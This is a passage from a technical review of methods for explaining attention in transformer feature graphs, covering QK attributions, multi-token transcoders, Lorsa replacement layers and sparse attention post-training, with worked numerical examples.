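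The paths of Dunefsky and colleagues list each head as a node, so dividing an edge by its attention weight gives a constant. An edge in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues combines all heads, so dividing by one attention weight doesn't give a constant. Suppose two heads connect the same pair of features, with fixed parts of 2 and −1. If the heads attend to the source with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on one prompt, the edge weight is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 on another prompt, it is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The earlier feature promotes the later one on the first prompt and suppresses it on the second, although the model's parameters are the same.

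Ge and colleagues describe their graph as linear "with respect to a single input". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs fall short of their ideal, a graph whose units and edges are valid on every input. When they study weights across prompts, they include only the direct path between features at the same token. They consider adding a table of fixed weights for every head, but point out that researchers would still need to know when each head attends where, and that the tables would omit chains of several heads.

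A frozen graph also understates the effect of a feature that steers attention, and can give it the wrong sign, as the running example showed. Variation between prompts is a separate problem that would remain even if every attention pattern on the original prompt were fully explained.

### Multi-token transcoders

An ordinary transcoder processes one token at a time, so it cannot represent information moving between tokens. Jermyn and colleagues developed a version that can, the multi-token transcoder. It takes the residual stream over a whole text and predicts the output of an attention layer. An encoder first computes the activation of each feature at every source position. The transcoder then moves these activations to later positions and decodes them there:

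$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i}\Bigl(\lambda_{f0}\,\mathbb{1}[i=j] + \sum_h \lambda_{fh}\,A^{h}_{ij}\Bigr)\,a_f^{(j)}.$$

Biases are left out here. The learned weights $\lambda_{fh}$ determine how much feature $f$ uses each head's attention pattern, and $\lambda_{f0}$ lets the feature stay at its own token. For example, suppose a feature has activation 2 at some position, and two heads attend to that position with attention weights 0.5 and 0.25. If the feature's learned weights for those heads are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, an activation of 2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.8 arrives at the destination.

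A multi-token transcoder takes the original model's attention patterns $A^h$ as given, just as a frozen graph does. Its advantage is that each feature has a fixed combination of heads and a visible source and destination. Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads and had similar head weights.

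When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked worse. This suggests that the model spreads a single attention behaviour over several heads, so tracing each head separately may split up one mechanism.

The researchers also asked whether the information a head moves is coupled to where the head moves it. If the two were independent, ordinary features, learned without regard to attention, should describe the moved information as well as multi-token features, which are learned together with their movement. In one comparison, the researchers sent sparse autoencoder features through whichever head moved them most in the given text. The multi-token features looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers considered weak evidence of coupling.

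In another comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations at each token, then trained a second decoder to predict the attention output by moving each of those features through one head. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder trained normally. The error was slightly lower when very few features were active, and similar or much higher otherwise. They concluded that the two are probably coupled and that researchers should study them together.

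The evidence is preliminary, and the researchers present it that way. It comes from one model, and much of it rests on inspecting features by eye. It raises a concern about the features that a frozen graph uses as units, but it does not show that any edge in the graph has the wrong value. Those features come from dictionaries trained at single positions, and the graph multiplies them by whatever attention weights the model computes for the prompt. If the model learned the content and its destination together, those features may divide the information differently from the heads that carry it.

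### Reading a behaviour without its pattern

Jermyn and colleagues write that in many cases it is fine to study a behaviour without explaining the attention pattern, because one can look at the texts on which a feature is active and see where it attends. For instance, they found a feature that tracks negative sentiment about to be reversed, and its role was clear from examples.

Dunefsky and colleagues provide a stricter test, since they identified features without reading the texts that activated them. For one feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the largest contributions from its own token came from semicolon features. Other contributions came through attention heads, from features for a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and confirmed this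 by checking the texts that activated it most. To make this guess, they needed to know what information the heads had moved from the earlier tokens, but not why the heads had attended to them.

Researchers can also use a frozen graph to identify a question about attention, then answer it with other methods. Hanna and Ameisen did this when studying how Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. Their graphs showed that features for a rhyme sound at the end of the first line activate similar features in the second. They concluded from separate interventions that features marking the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first. This approach works when researchers can guess which features steer the attention. Jermyn and colleagues agree that an explanation of how a model answers a multiple-choice question has to include the attention pattern, because choosing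 which position to attend to is most of the task.

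## Adding query-key explanations back to feature graphs

A feature graph with frozen attention patterns does not show which heads carried each edge or why those heads attended where they did. Since 2025, researchers have tried to fill this gap by explaining attention scores separately, training more readable replacements for attention layers, and retraining models to attend to fewer positions. They have used these methods to explain several behaviours that graphs with frozen attention could not, but in all of them the weights of edges through attention still depend on the input.

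### Finding the heads behind an edge

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added two kinds of information to Anthropic's attribution graphs. Head loadings show how much each attention head contributes to an edge. QK attributions show why a head attended to the edge's source. This second method applies the bilinear expansion to the head's score for one pair of positions and lists the feature pairs by the size of their contribution to the score, with a readable label for each feature.

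Ge and colleagues had already combined QK attributions with a feature graph, but for the indirect object task they knew which heads to examine from other researchers' manual analysis. Choosing heads on an arbitrary prompt requires knowing how much each head contributes to every edge. These contributions are hard to compute in a transcoder graph, even with cross-layer transcoders, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with depth.

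Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through two heads in a row. Each edge then has three parts, carried by the attention heads, the MLP and the residual connection. If the source feature $s$ is at position $j$ and the target feature $t$ is at position $i$, head $h$ contributes

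$$a_s\,a_t\,\bigl(d_t^{\top}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,d_s\bigr)\,A^{h}_{ij}.$$

A head's loading is the product of the two feature activations, the head's fixed part and its attention weight. For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 3, and two heads connect the features. The first head has a fixed part of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8, so its loading is 2.4. The second has a fixed part of 0.3 and an attention weight of 0.1, so its loading is 0.18. The first head's score is the one worth explaining because that head accounts for 93 per cent of the attention part of the connection.

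Unlike the value edge between transcoder features, this formula uses the target's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector, because the encoder here only measures how active a feature is and is not a step in a replacement model. The formula also multiplies by the target's activation, which does not change the relative sizes of the head loadings into one target. The attention weight is still a constant recorded on the prompt, so the graph keeps its frozen attention patterns. QK attributions are added to explain the scores behind those patterns.

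Checkpointing with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream leaves the original MLPs in place, so the MLP's part of an edge is a gradient through the model's own neurons. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these edges are no longer linear and may be uninterpretable or specific to the prompt.

They had also tried two designs that keep the transcoders and represent the attention layers with either multi-token transcoders or sparse autoencoders on attention outputs. In both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Jermyn and colleagues had earlier combined attention-output features with cross-layer transcoders. This located the attention computation in particular layers and positions but helped less than they expected, because the new features were often easy to guess from the old graph.

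### Why the model attends to "Sally"

Given a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The frozen graph for this prompt has a strong direct edge from features on the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name.

Head loadings showed that a small set of heads carried the relevant edges. The QK attributions suggested that these heads use two heuristics, attending to any name and attending in particular to the name of an aunt or uncle.

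The information that the name belongs to an aunt must first reach the "Sally" token. Most edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. In these heads, query features for first names interact with key features for titles that come before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This differs from the standard induction circuit, in which the earlier head simply attends one position back. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, although they expect it to matter. In a text with several titled names, for instance, each name should attend to the most recent title.

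To test the explanation, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on the "Sally" token, but only within the QK circuits of heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Because the heads could still copy the same information, the result must come from a change in where they attended. This is better causal evidence than the early studies of GPT-2, but it does not isolate a single feature pair, since the suppressed key features interact with every query feature at the destination.

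Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending in its place, which researchers call the hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they could produce the same change by steering fewer than half as many heads. So when the patterns are not frozen, the other heads' attention changes in response to the intervention and partly undoes it. Freezing prevents this response, so it can make a small group of heads look more necessary than it is.

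### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

Another prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). The earlier graph contained edges from "small" features to "large" features. The researchers had guessed that special heads reverse a word's meaning, but they could not use the graph to confirm this or to determine what would trigger such heads.

Head loadings again identified a small group of heads. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side of these heads made the model predict French synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The query features therefore help determine whether the model predicts an antonym or a synonym, but a graph of value paths cannot include them.

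In the multiple-choice case, the prompt is a question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The frozen graph has a direct edge from the "B" token to the output "B", but does not show why the model copied "B" rather than "A" or "C". The QK attributions centre on "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers on any text. They also interact with query features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens this tendency.

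Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In further runs, they also added these features to option A or option C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer validated the mechanism.

How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains unclear. The graph traces the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 in the context of the war and to features for "end of World War II" in the question. Beyond that, error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens. Explaining the attention pattern left this earlier step unexplained because the dictionaries did not capture enough of its computation.

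### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

The researchers traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong inputs from the "banana" token. The input features vary somewhat between the prompts, but the opposite answers are explained by which heads carry the edge, not by this variation. A group the researchers call concordance heads carries the edge when the statement is true, and a different group, the discordance heads, carries it when the statement is false.

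The QK attributions show how each group responds to the combination of colour and fruit:

| Feature pair | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" with "banana" | raises it | lowers it |
| "red" with "banana" | lowers it | raises it |

A weighted sum of separate features could not perform this check in general, because the scores for yellow bananas and red cherries would have the same total as the scores for red bananas and yellow cherries. A product lets each combination have its own sign. The comparison that decides the answer therefore happens in the part of the head that a frozen graph treats as given.

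On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the queries of both the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" even with moderate steering. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest this may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas a single mismatch is enough to reject it. They offer this only as an explanation consistent with the experiments.

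The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model answers "Yes", and the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". Query features for numbers that are five apart interact with the "5" feature, and these interactions reverse sign when the prompt has a 6 instead. Here too, there was no clear evidence that the model first calculates the sum.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on any prompt or dictionary, tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. When two positions both contain a direction with a positive eigenvalue, that direction raises the attention score between them, while a direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers it. The weights therefore favour matches in concordance heads and mismatches in discordance heads. It is still unclear which kinds of properties these heads can check.

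### What remains manual

QK attributions explain scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", a researcher may need to know why the other positions scored lower. The method can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so researchers have to look for them manually.

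A researcher has a lot to look through, because at the last token of a 100-token text each head has 100 scores, each with its own list of feature pairs. Expanding the difference between two scores would remove the terms they share, but the researcher would still have to choose which position to compare with the highest-scoring one. Researchers also label heads based on the prompt under study, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect a head to have only that role on other texts.

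HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, approaches this last problem by displaying one head's behaviour across many texts. It can also compute QK attributions for any pair of positions. In one poem, for example, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair matches a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only the QK circuit distinguishes this rhyming behaviour from literal repetition.

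HeadVis also showed that correct explanations of individual scores may not yield a general rule. For the early head that attends between the two tokens of a year, QK attributions on individual texts pair the token "1" with a three-digit ending such as "776", which suggests that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

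With some manual work, the tool can also trace an attention pattern back to an earlier head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently unrelated "a". The top feature pair combined an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature on the "a". Luger and colleagues searched the other heads and found one that had copied the Zambian feature to the "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the other African countries they tried, attention mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

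HeadVis also does not explain competition between positions. A head could, for example, attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, and they say any logic based on competition among keys would be "invisible to us".

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, automates the tracing instead. Its units are whole heads and MLPs, so it needs no dictionary, but it can't identify the features that influenced where a head attended. It measures a component's influence on a head as the standard deviation of its contributions to the scores at different positions, which accounts for part of the competition between positions. A component that adds the same amount to every score gets zero. In the running example, key feature *c* adds 2, 0 and 0 to the three scores and gets 0.94,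 while *d* adds 1, 1 and 0 and gets 0.47. But like relative attention, this measure includes variation among low scores that softmax suppresses.

UNPACK's advantage over a frozen graph is that it includes the query and key routes in the trace itself. Its results also give some indication of how much a trace loses by ignoring part of attention. On the indirect object task, it ranks the correct name first on 97 per cent of prompts, but on only 21 per cent when it follows only the keys. At greater depth, MLPs and early heads get large scores because many paths run through them, even if they matter little. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on the indirect object task.

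### Training a replacement for attention

Several researchers have tried to replace attention layers with a sparse equivalent, as transcoders do for MLPs. One attempt was the wide layer of many heads that Jermyn and colleagues could not train well, which they called an attention replacement layer. A penalty encouraged each head to be simple:

$$\bigl(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

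The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ denotes the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The range for $\beta$ is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms into different heads while keeping a single mechanism, such as induction, in one head. For example, take $\beta = 0.75$ and let all nonzero singular values be 1. If a layer implements four unrelated idioms of the "keep … in mind" kind, four separate rank-1 heads have a total penalty of 4, while one combined head with rank 4 in both circuits has a penalty of $16^{0.75} = 8$. An induction mechanism with rank 4 in both circuits also has a penalty of 8 as a single head, but splitting its QK circuit among four heads that each keep the full OV circuit would raise the total to $4 \times 4^{0.75}$, or about 11.3.

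This design was sensible, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to scale the layer to many heads, and they had to choose many settings without a clear measure for comparing the options. They concluded that the approach could probably work, though not easily.

In the same month, April 2025, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University published a design that did train successfully. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa layer takes the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict its output, using thousands of heads of which only a few are active at each token. Each head reads a single direction $w_v$ from the residual stream and writes a single direction $w_o$. Its activation at position $i$ is

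$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j),$$

and it adds $z_i\,w_o$ to the output if it is among the most active heads at that token. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 Lorsa heads, 64 of them active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active.

Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. Each Lorsa head still computes its pattern $A$ by multiplying queries by keys and applying softmax, so both obstacles remain. He and colleagues also wanted one-dimensional QK circuits, but reconstruction became markedly worse when they reduced the dimension. They therefore kept the original head dimension and let groups of heads share query and key weights. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares one set of weights, so a layer has 96 different attention patterns.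 This is eight times as many as in the original layer, and each pattern is as complex as before.

Many of the units are still more specific than ordinary heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and its value direction reads features for "you" and "your". On the query side, its attention depends mainly on features for the current token, which is one that often comes before "you", such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, it depends mainly on features for "you" preceded by that same token. Two of the model's original heads implement this unit almost equally, so neither head's attention pattern shows the whole mechanism.

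In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt "36+62=" activates three Lorsa heads for each number. For 36, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits 4, 5 and 6, and a third to last digits 6, 7 and 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. An automated interpretability test on Pythia-160M gave similar results for Lorsa heads and attention-output features. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three.

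One reason for caution is that most Lorsa heads never become active. He and colleagues also worry that heads that share QK weights may not be understandable on their own. They could not find Lorsa heads that form circuits through queries or keys, as the two steps of induction do. The ICLR 2026 version is more positive about circuits. In it, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that an early attempt to make a toy transformer fully sparse revealed clean global circuits. They also describe induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens.

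A Lorsa head may not compute attention in the same way as the original model. Lorsa is trained only to match the original layer's outputs, so it could match them with different attention patterns, and its QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. A QK attribution for a Lorsa head therefore explains the replacement's attention, and a separate test is needed to show that the explanation holds for the original heads.

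Researchers also disagree about how strong the case is for splitting heads into new units. He and colleagues find that about a quarter of their units are spread over several original heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that such spreading occurs, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit does not meet this standard, because both heads that implement it are recognisable induction heads.

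### Complete replacement models

A Lorsa layer can replace attention in a feature graph, just as a transcoder replaces an MLP. OpenMOSS introduced the combination of Lorsa layers and transcoders in February 2026 as "complete replacement models", according to the project page of its software library *Llamascopium*. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of the website Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

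Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the graphs as containing both transcoder nodes and Lorsa nodes. Selecting a Lorsa node opens a list of the features that contributed most to its attention. The list includes feature pairs and the "marginal" contributions of single features. A feature's marginal contribution is normally the sum of the contributions of all pairs that contain it. Like gradient credit, marginal contributions count each pair twice, so they make sense only if we read the query side and the key side separately.

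The design lists the score's feature pairs in a panel next to the graph instead of turning them into edges. Neuronpedia does not specify whether the ordinary edges hold the Lorsa attention patterns fixed, but they probably do. With a fixed pattern, a Lorsa node's activation is a weighted sum of earlier features, which ordinary edges can represent. A separate list would also be less necessary if the edges already included the effects of queries and keys. Either way, the softmax inside each Lorsa head makes the attention weights depend on the text, so edges into a Lorsa node cannot be input-invariant.

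Complete replacement models have two advantages over the graphs of Kamath and colleagues. They keep transcoders, and with them the linear edges through MLPs, and they give attention a node at every layer, which divides long chains of heads into single steps. But replacing every layer risks accumulating errors, which is why Kamath and colleagues rejected similar designs. "Complete" means that both MLP and attention layers are replaced, so the graph is not necessarily linear.

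### Retraining a model to attend to less

The remaining approach changes the model instead of the analysis. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continue training an existing model so that each head uses as few connections between positions as possible. They add a gate to every connection, which is open with probability

$$\Pr(\text{gate}_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}.$$

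A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the model to predict text almost as well as before. The strength of the penalty on open gates automatically increases while predictions are good enough and decreases when they become too poor.

Both models that Draye and colleagues tested could do without nearly all of their connections:

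| Model | Prediction loss before | Prediction loss after | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The increases in loss correspond to drops of about 2 and 5 per cent in the geometric mean probability that the models give the correct next token. For GPT-2, which the researchers trained on 64-token texts, 0.22 per cent of connections is fewer than ten per head.

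The retrained models also need fewer attention heads and connections for a given task. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across the standard tasks in both models, the number of heads needed fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5, and the number of connections by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

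Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original dense GPT-2 and the retrained model, and computed ten pruned attribution graphs. They measured how much of each edge passes through each head and each key-query pair (a connection between two positions in one head). To cover 90 per cent of an edge's attribution, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. The analysis can skip closed connections because they contribute exactly zero, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

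Fewer connections also mean fewer attention scores to explain. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five key-query pairs in late layers carried 80 per cent of the attribution from "large" features to the output "small". The original model needed more than forty heads for the same share. Draye and colleagues could then examine what influenced the queries and keys of all five pairs. The queries responded mainly to features for tokens in quotation marks or brackets, and the keys to features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the French example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the two results agree only loosely, because Kamath and colleagues found the important "opposite" features on the query side.

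The method simplifies attention but does not make it linear. To compute their graphs, Draye and colleagues still freeze all the nonlinear operations, as Ameisen and colleagues do. The gates themselves depend on a product of queries and keys. Each connection's weight also still depends on the other connections, because the layer applies softmax before it closes the gates. Suppose a head with 64 dimensions has one connection with $q\cdot k = 4$, whose gate is almost always open, and another with $q\cdot k = -4$, whose gate is almost always closed. Attention layers with this dimension divide these products by 8, which gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The closed position therefore contributes 37 per cent as much as the open one to the softmax total, and a feature at the closed position can still change the open connection's weight.

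The explanations describe the retrained model, which may solve a task differently from the original. This matters less if developers are willing to use the sparse model instead, and the sparse OLMo performed about as well as the original on the benchmarks tested. Draye and colleagues leave open how the method would affect larger models and tasks that require dense or long-range attention. They also lacked the resources to train cross-layer transcoders for OLMo, so the evidence that sparsity simplifies feature graphs comes only from GPT-2.
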